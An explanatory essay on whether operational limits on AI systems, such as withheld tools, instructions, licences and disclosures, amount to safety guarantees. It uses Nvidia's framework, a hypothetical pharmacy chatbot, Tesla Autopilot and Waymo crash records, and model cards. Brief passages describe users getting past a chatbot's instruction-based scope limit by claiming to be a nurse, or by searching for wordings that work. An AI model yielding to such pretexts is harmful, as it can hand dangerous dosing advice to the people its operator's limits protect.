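# Whether the Operational Limits of an AI System Can Be Relied On as Safety Guarantees

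## What operational limits are and what a safety guarantee requires

An operational limit is any bound on what an AI system can do, where it runs, what people use it for or how widely its developer deploys it. Some limits are technical, such as the lack of an internet connection or of the software tools needed to send an email. Others exist as instructions, contracts or labels, such as a licence that forbids military use. Developers, regulators and users often treat both kinds as reasons to believe that a system is safe. The strength of such a reason depends mostly on what happens when a user, or the system itself, acts against the limit.

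Nvidia, a chipmaker that also publishes AI models, argues for limits in its safety framework. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) states that an effective way to make a hazard more predictable is to "restrict the scope and use of a model". For example, a developer can narrow the types of input a model accepts, bar certain applications through the licence, withhold tools such as web browsing, or withhold advanced autonomy, such as the ability to set itself new sub-goals or run long tasks. The framework took effect in August 2025 and covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which Nvidia said it was not developing at the time.

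The idea has a sound basis in engineering. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that nobody can properly evaluate the safety of a general-purpose model that lacks a defined operating envelope, because it has too many possible applications, and so too many possible harms, to work through. A developer who knows that a model will only count boxes on shop shelves can list most of the ways it might go wrong.

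That benefit depends on the model staying on the shop floor, as Simkin and colleagues acknowledge in one place. They sort models into five risk classes and allow a model to drop from the highest class to the one below only if Nvidia tests it within a well-defined operational design domain (the conditions under which its designers mean it to work) and then technically restricts it to those conditions. In their passage on predictability, they set no such requirements and count a licence clause as a restriction, just as they do a missing tool.

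*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined this passage. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nvidia scored 16 per cent overall, against a median of 18. It scored 7 per cent on assurance processes, which supply positive evidence that a model will not cause harm. The researchers credited Nvidia with describing some approaches to assuring constrained capabilities. They found no credible plans for going further, for example to cover models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and no statement of the assumptions on which the measures depend. They read only published documents, so Nvidia's internal practice may be better than its score. The score does show that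 an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether the limits would hold.

### Three kinds of limit

Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website. It has no tool for placing orders, and the pharmacy has instructed the chatbot's language model to discuss only opening hours. The pharmacy tells customers in a notice beside the text box that the chatbot answers only questions about opening hours.

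The missing order tool is a capability restriction, a limit that removes or withholds an ability. Customers cannot talk the chatbot into ordering opioids, however they word the request, because the chatbot is not connected to the ordering system. This remains true until somebody at the pharmacy connects them. The restriction covers only ordering, so it does not protect a customer who asks how many sleeping pills she can take with wine.

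The instruction to keep to opening hours is a scope limit. It specifies the tasks, places or users the operator intends, whether or not the system could go beyond them. A general language model learns a lot about medicines in training, and the instruction doesn't remove that knowledge. The chatbot might therefore decline the sleeping-pill question a thousand times and then answer it when a customer claims to be a nurse.

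The notice is a disclosure, a statement of the system's limits. It helps if a customer reads it and takes her question to the pharmacist, but it doesn't change how the chatbot behaves toward a customer who hasn't read it.

The same words can describe a weak limit or a strong one, depending on its enforcement, meaning whatever makes it hold when the user or the system acts against it. If the pharmacy replaced the language model with a program that can only print a timetable, "opening hours only" would become a capability restriction, even though the notice stayed the same. Nvidia's measures also differ in enforcement. Withheld tools and narrowed inputs are capability restrictions, provided they are built into software that the user cannot alter. Licence terms are scope limits, which a court may enforce after the harm. Model cards, which record a model's assumptions and known limitations, are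 disclosures. Simkin and colleagues concede that a developer has fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download a model. This is because anyone who has the file can connect it to the web browser that Nvidia left out.

### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a claim that a stated harm will not occur, or will stay below a stated rate, under all of a stated set of conditions. "The chatbot only discusses opening hours" is not a safety guarantee because it states no harm, rate or conditions. A guarantee for the pharmacy might be that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 will contain a dose that would injure someone who took it, no matter what members of the public type, as long as the pharmacy keeps the present model and instructions.

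Naming the harm helps distinguish safety from a system doing what it was meant to do. Khlaaf separates a system requirement, which is what somebody wants a system to do, from safety, which concerns the damage a system does to its surroundings. She objects that AI developers conflate the two and count a system as safe when it does what they intended. Suppose the chatbot discusses only opening hours, but tells a diabetic customer that the shop is open on Sunday when it is shut. The customer is left without insulin even though the scope limit held.

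The conditions matter because hazards lie in a system's environment. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that the American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own. It also reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether a system meets its safety requirements, and that the failures come instead from requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard. Its example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function that could push the nose down, where the process had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. An AI system can likewise cause harm while every limit works as specified, if whoever wrote the limits overlooked that harm.

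AI companies most often leave out the permitted rate of failure. Some aviation requirements allow a failure only if it is not expected to occur even once in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type. Stelling and colleagues looked for something comparable in the twelve frameworks, and gave as a model a less than 1 per cent chance of economic damage exceeding $500 million in a year. No company scored above zero for quantifying both severity and probability.

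Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a guarantee. A safety case organizes them into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends borrowing the form from aviation and nuclear power, where it is already common. A safety case may rest on an inability argument, the claim that a system cannot cause a particular harm even if someone tries to make it do so. Bloomfield and Rushby value safety cases partly because outsiders can challenge them before anyone grants permission to operate.

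Assurance must continue after release. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which fits its process to those of the US Department of Defense, has phases for preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. Maintenance is easy to neglect when the limits are written instructions. If an employee adds "and answer simple questions about our products" to the chatbot's instructions, the earlier test results no longer apply.

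### What a clean record can show

An operator may offer a track record instead of a safety case, for example that its chatbot has run since spring and nothing has gone wrong. Such a record is evidence, and we can calculate how strong it is with simple arithmetic.

Let p be the probability that one use ends in the harm, and let n be the number of uses so far. If the uses are independent and p stays the same throughout, the probability of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. Now look for the largest p that could still plausibly have produced the clean record. By the usual convention, "plausibly" means with a probability of at least 5 per cent, so the boundary lies where

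(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. The equation becomes n × p ≈ 3, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the true failure rate may be zero, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence it could still be as high as 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If the pharmacy chain rolls the chatbot out to a million uses, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 failures. To support the guarantee of at most one failure in 100,000 conversations, the pharmacy would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. For one in a million, it would need about three million. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that everyday techniques do not scale up to provide it.

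Even this reading of the record is generous, because it assumes that failures occur at random. Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic. A worn electrical part breaks at a measurable average rate, whereas a program fails whenever a particular circumstance triggers a flaw, and keeps doing so until somebody changes the design. She concludes that measuring software safety through random failure rates is infeasible and distracts from the design faults that matter.

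That conclusion seems a little too strong for the pharmacy. Customers' questions arrive in a more or less random mix, so a failure rate per question has a clear meaning even if each flaw is perfectly regular. But the rate applies only to that mix. A thousand answers about Sunday hours are almost no evidence of how the system will answer a question about sleeping pills. And a person who wants to break the limit doesn't ask at random but searches for a wording that works, which he can then use every time and pass on to others. So the rule of three applies only as long as the users and the questions stay the same, while a guarantee has to cover the conditions it names even if they haven't occurred yet.

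### Expected harm, and what each limit does to it

Khlaaf follows the ordinary engineering usage in which risk combines the probability of a hazard with its severity. Adding the number of uses gives a total:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate per use × average severity of a failure

If a chatbot failure costs a customer £20 on average, mostly in wasted journeys, a million uses at a failure rate of 0.3 per cent cost customers £60,000 in total. Each of the pharmacy's limits affects different factors in this calculation.

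| Limit | Number of uses | Failure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order tool (capability restriction) | Little change | Zero for wrong orders sent by the chatbot; unchanged for bad advice | Lower, since a failure ends in words and never in a delivery |
| Opening hours only (scope limit) | Lower if customers with other questions go elsewhere | Lower for as long as the model follows the instruction | Unchanged when the model strays |
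| Notice (disclosure) | Lower if customers read it and stay away | Unchanged | Lower if customers check the answer with a pharmacist |

Only the first row contains a zero, and it applies to one harm. The other entries depend on how a model or customers behave, which somebody would have to measure.

Limits on the number of users deserve some suspicion. Running a trial with 10,000 uses instead of a million cuts the expected harm from £60,000 to £600, which is a good reason to start small, but each customer in the trial faces the same risk as in a full release. A small trial also produces little evidence. After 100 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and the operator learns the true figure only after lifting the limit that kept the harm small.

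Nvidia measures risk differently. Simkin and colleagues multiply a frequency score (1 to 4) by the sum of two severity scores and the sum of two observability scores, one of which is predictability. The total ranges from 1 to 64. A restriction on scope affects the predictability score, which is 2 for a hazard that strikes at random and 0.5 for a localised one. If a hazard has the worst score on every measure, improving predictability from worst to best lowers its total from 64 to 40. The formula does not include the number of uses.

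Such a score may help engineers compare hazards, as Nvidia intends, but it cannot serve as the permitted rate in a guarantee. In the framework's worked example, on disinformation, three controls (blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests, and watermarking the output) lower the risk from 49 to 5. Stelling and colleagues object that Nvidia explains neither how it got those numbers nor why 5 is acceptable. No combination of the scores Nvidia lists multiplies to 49, so the example is probably only a template.

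### Road barriers and AI guardrails

Developers commonly call the filters and rules around a model "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announced a study of the concept, suggested that the metaphor may be too simple and asked what safety engineering could offer instead.

An engineer designing a steel barrier for a bend in the road can calculate how much energy the posts and rail must absorb when a vehicle hits them. A 1,500-kilogram car that strikes the barrier at 100 kilometres an hour and an angle of 20 degrees is moving towards it at about 9.5 metres a second. Half the mass times the square of that speed is roughly 68 kilojoules. The engineer can calculate whether the barrier will absorb that much, drive a car into a specimen to check, and work out how much more steel a lorry would require.

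Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software checks what the user types, what the model retrieves, which tools it calls and what it answers. Designers can't calculate the limits of these checks as an engineer calculates the load a structure will bear, because they have no scale for measuring how hard a question is for a filter to stop. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the underlying reason is that engineers show a system meets its specification largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, but they seldom have that understanding of behaviour the system has learned from data.

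Simkin and colleagues answer that when safeguards are layered at several points, the rest still work if one fails. Two filters that each miss one bad request in 100 will together miss one in 10,000, but only if their mistakes are independent. Filters built from similar models and similar data may well miss the same requests, in which case the second adds little. Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia 10 per cent for evidence that its safeguards suffice, because it asserts the benefit of layers without showing that these particular layers are enough.

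### Four questions to ask of any limit

Operational limits differ in what holds them in place. The limit on the pharmacy's order tool holds because no connection exists. The rule about opening hours depends on the model's tendency to follow instructions, and the notice depends on the customer's willingness to read it. A limit set by a licence depends on somebody being prepared to sue.

Who can lift the limit, and how easily, also matters. A developer at the pharmacy could connect the order tool in an afternoon, but would have to do it deliberately. Any customer with patience can try to lift the rule about opening hours, from home and without permission. If the pharmacy had published the model for download, anyone who downloaded it could remove the instruction by deleting a line of text.

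A safety guarantee requires that the limit be tested at its edge. Questions about Sunday hours test the middle of the chatbot's scope, where nobody expected trouble. A customer who asks which painkillers the shop will have in stock on Sunday and how many to take is testing the edge. Testers need to try as hard as a determined user would to get past the limit, because the failure of a weaker attempt doesn't show that the limit would hold against such a user. Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia a zero on the criterion of showing that its tests match the efforts of potential attackers.

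A breach may go unnoticed. Customers complain about a wrong delivery, but a wrong dose may cause an illness that nobody connects with a chatbot, and the pharmacy will have no record of the failure unless somebody reads the conversations. If customers report one failure in ten, 1,000 uses without a complaint are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, ten times the upper bound that the rule of three gives when every failure is detected.

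## Cars limited to certain roads: Tesla Autopilot and Waymo

Engineers design each automated driving system for a particular set of conditions, which they call its operational design domain. These conditions usually include the type of road, geographic area, weather, light, range of speeds and state of the lane markings. A system designed only for dry motorways in daylight, for example, doesn't need to handle cyclists, traffic lights or ice, as long as it is used only in those conditions.

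SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the whole driving task while it is running, though often only within a domain. Tesla classes its Autopilot as Level 2. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla largely left it to drivers to keep Autopilot within its domain, whereas Waymo itself decides where its cars may go.

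### A domain left to the driver

Autopilot combines two features. One holds a set speed and slows the car behind other traffic, and the other, Autosteer, keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's owner's manuals described Autosteer as a feature for highways and other limited-access roads, and asked drivers to stay fully attentive. Tesla also recommended against using it on slippery roads. But drivers could generally turn Autopilot on in a two-lane street with traffic lights or on a wet road. The domain was a scope limit, and Tesla relied mainly on disclosure to uphold it.

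The driver in a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, had been using Autopilot outside its domain. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can only make recommendations, later asked six manufacturers of Level 2 systems, including Tesla, to add safeguards that confine a system to the conditions they designed it for (NTSB, 2021). The Board saw no great technical obstacle, because such systems can already determine where a car is and what type of road it is on.

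Tesla replied that domain limits do not apply to a system like Autopilot, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This argument has some merit, since a driver can see fog or roadworks that are missing from a map and is legally responsible for the car. However, Tesla also relied on the driver to notice when Autopilot was about to make a mistake. If the same person chooses where to use the system and supervises it, a single lapse of judgement can remove both protections. The Board added that humans are generally poor at monitoring and become complacent when a system works well for long periods.

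The Board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can act against defects, to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers included such safeguards. NHTSA answered that it had no plans to do so and would use its enforcement powers if it found systems that did not perform as designed. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, in circumstances the Board considered very similar to the Williston crash. The Board named NHTSA's inaction as a contributing cause.

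After another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, the Board asked NHTSA to determine whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its domain posed an unreasonable risk. By February 2021, the Board had rated the other five manufacturers' responses to its advice to manufacturers as acceptable, although they had not finished the work, and Tesla's response as unacceptable. The other five also made Level 2 systems, so Tesla could not easily argue that the advice made no sense for a car with a driver.

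### What investigators found in 956 crashes

NHTSA had meanwhile begun investigating Teslas that crashed into emergency vehicles or crews. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22002) of about two million cars. It closed the analysis in April 2024 and summarised it in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer by moving the steering wheel, while the cruise control kept the car going.

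In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA describes how it judged whether drivers had been watching the road, including by measuring, where it could, how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It could do this for 109 of the frontal collisions. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at seven metres per second squared, stops in about 117 metres. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where the data showed the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or began braking less than a second before the impact.

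These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. In March 2023, for example, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child in time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and attributed the gap to the design as well as to the drivers. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to correct the steering and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, which discouraged them from taking part in the driving. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed automatically. Their names also tended to include words such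 as "assist", while "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control.

The crash counts cannot be used to calculate a crash rate, because Tesla doesn't know how often its cars crash. A car mostly sends an automatic report when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. Even then, a damaged antenna or a lack of mobile coverage can prevent the report. So EA22002 cannot show whether people drove more or less safely with Autopilot than without it. The argument for a defect is based on the circumstances of the crashes, particularly how many of them an attentive driver would have avoided.

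The figures only partly show how many crashes an enforced domain would have prevented. The 145 crashes on slippery roads make up 31 per cent of the 467, and NHTSA observed that drivers in this group were using Autopilot outside Tesla's recommendations. NHTSA did not sort the frontal collisions by type of road. An inattentive driver can also hit a stationary vehicle on a motorway, where Tesla intended people to use the system. Blocking Autopilot elsewhere would have prevented some of these crashes, but drivers on motorways would still have needed better monitoring.

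### A recall that left the roads open

On 12 December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla filed recall 23V838 for all two million cars and conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update in five parts, which NHTSA listed in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The changes included more prominent warnings on two models, closer monitoring of drivers just after they switched Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla also added an optional setting that cancels cruise control as well as Autosteer when the driver nudges the wheel, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realises she must take over.

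The remaining part dealt with drivers' ability to engage Autopilot off the highway. Tesla made its attention checks stricter as a car approached traffic lights and similar controls on such roads. The Safety Board had been asking since the Williston crash for a block on using Autopilot there, but Tesla did not add one.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update on the day it closed EA22002. According to *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the inquiry covers misuse, drivers' confusion about which features are on, and use in environments for which Tesla did not design the system. NHTSA already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, spread across all three categories. That number means little without the miles driven, since a good remedy could reduce crashes and still leave 20. Better evidence comes from a test at NHTSA's research centre, where testers covered the cabin camera and found no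 difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. They also found that a driver could change the optional setting while driving, and it was off by default in cars already on the road.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 per cent, by January 2026. This figure does not measure whether the update worked. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result of its inquiry by late 2026.

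### Enforcement through the courts

A lawsuit can also pressure a manufacturer to enforce a limit. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to pick up his phone. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

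Tesla blamed the driver and asked the court to reject the main claims before trial. The judge refused. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, she held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed to handle, such as the two-lane street where the crash happened. In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and awarded about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the punitive damages at $200 million.

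The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The two sides disagree over whether Tesla's disclosures shifted responsibility to the driver. The family and Angulo argue that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect. On 9 November 2026, it was still asking the appeals court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

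Even if the verdict stands, lawsuits enforce a domain unevenly. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. If a driver's family had sued and a jury had divided the fault in the same way, the family would have received nothing in most states. The Benavides jury also heard criticism of Autopilot's name and of how it kept drivers engaged, so the award cannot be attributed to the missing road restriction alone.

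### Who decides where a Waymo car may go

A Waymo passenger requests a trip in an app rather than switching on a driving system. The company offers destinations within its service area, and the software plans a route over roads that Waymo has already mapped. The service area is a capability restriction for the passenger because she cannot send the car onto an unmapped mountain road, just as the pharmacy's customers cannot place an order through a chatbot that has no order tool.

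The restriction binds passengers much more firmly than it binds Waymo, which owns the cars and can lift it by changing the software and maps for all of them at once. Waymo says it assesses each new configuration of software and hardware against set criteria before release, and explains in a safety case why it considers the system safe enough for public roads. Approval requirements vary by state. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department and, for paid rides, from its public utilities commission. The NTSB found in 2021 that Arizona imposed minimal restrictions, and that without federal requirements a company could operate almost anywhere, even where conditions exceeded what its system could handle.

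### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas without a human driver. Waymo publishes how often these cars were in a crash that seriously injured or killed anyone, and compares this with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo: serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
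|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer such crashes than the benchmark, or 55 fewer. This implies that Waymo had three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58.

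The method comes from peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and compares Waymo with human drivers for each type of crash. They take human crashes from police records and human mileage from state data for the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. Adjusting for location matters because the human benchmark for San Francisco is almost four times that for Phoenix, so a comparison with the national average would mostly measure where Waymo operates.

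Applied to all 271.3 million miles, the method gives a 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only a 48 per cent reduction in rear-end collisions. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the rear-end figure includes cases in which a human driver hit a Waymo from behind.

Police never learn of some crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. This assumption favours Waymo by raising the human benchmark, but Waymo's crash rate is lower with or without it. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 per cent. Without the correction, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 and the reduction shrinks to 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes.

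Quartz relays several criticisms from the Los Angeles Times: the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, severe crashes are so rare that the counts are small, and much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The small count makes the result less certain but does not overturn it. The upper limit of the usual 95 per cent interval is 8.8 serious crashes, which is still 85 per cent below the benchmark of 58. If Waymo's true expected number were that high, it would record three or fewer in about one case in 40.

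The criticism about independence is stronger. Waymo's crash reports go to the federal regulator and anyone can download the data, so an outsider can redo the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent publications, Ars Technica and Understanding AI, reached conclusions that support Waymo's claim. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted insurance claims instead. Waymo reports that over 25 million miles its cars led to 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. The second comparison shows that Waymo's lower rate is not due only to the number of people driving old cars.

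### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how many miles would be needed. American roads then saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless fleet kills people less often than this, the rule of three requires it to drive

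3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. When Kalra and Paddock published, this looked like a reason to despair of road testing. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026 alone, and at that pace it passed 275 million in early July.

However, the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the record to June is consistent with a rate of up to 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the national figure for deaths. The upper bound rises to 1.7 if one was fatal and to 2.9 if all three were. So the mileage alone does not yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The very low number of serious injuries makes it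 likely that they do, since fatal crashes are mostly of the same kinds as those that cause serious injuries.

The calculation also assumes that the same system drove all the miles. Waymo changes its software regularly and groups the releases together, because each release alone would have too few miles. A fault introduced by a new release can therefore go unnoticed when its miles are combined with a hundred million driven without the fault.

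### School buses and flooded roads

A new Waymo release introduced such a fault on 20 August 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. After the release, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the lights were still flashing.

In its recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo said it had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could classify a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction, and the car would then drive on to clear the way. This rule makes sense when the car is behind a bus that is trying to pull out, but it produces the wrong behaviour when the car is beside a bus that is letting children off. The error recurs whenever the software classifies the situation the same way,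 which makes it the kind of systematic failure that Khlaaf contrasts with the random breakage of a worn part.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In one, the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases. Nobody was hurt, but by the rule of three, 25 violations without an injury are consistent with injuries in up to 12 per cent of such violations. None of the 25 appears in Waymo's crash statistics, which count only collisions. The cars were on mapped streets in cities where Waymo had chosen to operate, so they stayed within the limit on the service area.

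KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This would have narrowed the domain by time of day, and the taxi service would have lost about eight hours of business every school day. But it would have worked whatever the cause of the fault, because the cars would have been off the road during those hours. A software fix works only if the engineers have found the whole cause.

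Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. In December Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. By then the school district had counted at least five violations after Waymo assured it of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation that nobody notices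 doesn't lead to a citation.

NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the Safety Board has opened its own inquiry into Waymo and school buses.

Keeping a car out of bad weather is harder than keeping it within a neighbourhood, because the car can check its position against a map but must detect deep water with its sensors or be warned by the company. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mph road and did not stop fully. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the software could slow the car for standing water on faster roads without stopping it. Waymo tightened its weather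 restrictions and changed its maps the same day, then recalled all 3,791 vehicles.

One advantage of controlling its own domain is that Waymo could respond that quickly, without having to persuade thousands of owners to change a setting. The incident still shows that a domain can exclude floods on paper while the car has no dependable way to avoid them.

### A supervised car and a driverless one

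The crash records of Autopilot and Waymo are not directly comparable. Autopilot requires a human driver to watch the road, and many of the failures in EA22002 were human ones. Waymo's cars have no such driver who could be at fault or take over. Tesla sold Autopilot to private owners across the country, who could use it on rural highways at full speed, whereas nearly all of Waymo's miles come from city streets. Tesla also cannot count all its crashes, so there is no reliable rate to compare with Waymo's.

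Tesla and Waymo can be compared on how they handled use outside the domain. Tesla knew from its own recommendations that Autopilot was unsuited to slippery roads, and investigators found 145 crashes on them. A Waymo passenger cannot make the equivalent mistake, because the company decides when and where the car will run. Tesla is better compared with the other makers of Level 2 systems, who gave the Safety Board an acceptable response and worked on the restriction even though their cars also have drivers.

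Enforcing the domain also makes the safety record easier to interpret. Because Waymo's cars stay in five areas, researchers can compare them with people driving on the same streets, though the conclusions are limited to those streets. None of the five areas gets much snow, so Waymo's miles and the human benchmark both include very little driving in it. Waymo plans to expand to Detroit, where its existing record will be good evidence of how the cars handle red lights in summer but will include almost no evidence of how they brake on ice.

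## Written limits: model cards and the intended use of medical AI

Tesla's manuals specified where drivers should use Autopilot, but drivers could also use it elsewhere. Many AI models come with similar written limits, usually in a short document called a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted each card to explain in a page or two what the model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. Developers had often learned of systematic errors, for example in face recognition, only after the errors had affected people.

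The "Intended Use" section of a model card lists the uses and users the model's developers had in mind, followed by out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

A limit this precise is useful because a developer who builds the model into a product can enforce it with a line of code that rejects shorter texts. The product's users then face a capability restriction instead of a warning. Other cards set limits that developers can't enforce in code. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) quotes the card of Falcon-180B, a large language model that anyone can download. The card rules out "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation", but leaves each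 user to decide whether their assessment was adequate.

### How often developers state the limits

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the model cards on Hugging Face, a leading platform for publishing models. In October 2022 the platform held 74,970 models, of which 32,111, or 42.8 per cent, had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of all downloads. About three-quarters of the cards described how the developers had trained the model, but only 17.4 per cent had a section on its limitations. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39 per cent of the cards covered limitations. Of all the cards with a section on uses, 8.1 per cent mentioned uses to avoid.

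Practice may have improved since then. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60 per cent of 100 cards from the same platform listed out-of-scope uses. But that sample is small, and Liang and colleagues probably missed some warnings because they used software to sort sentences by topic.

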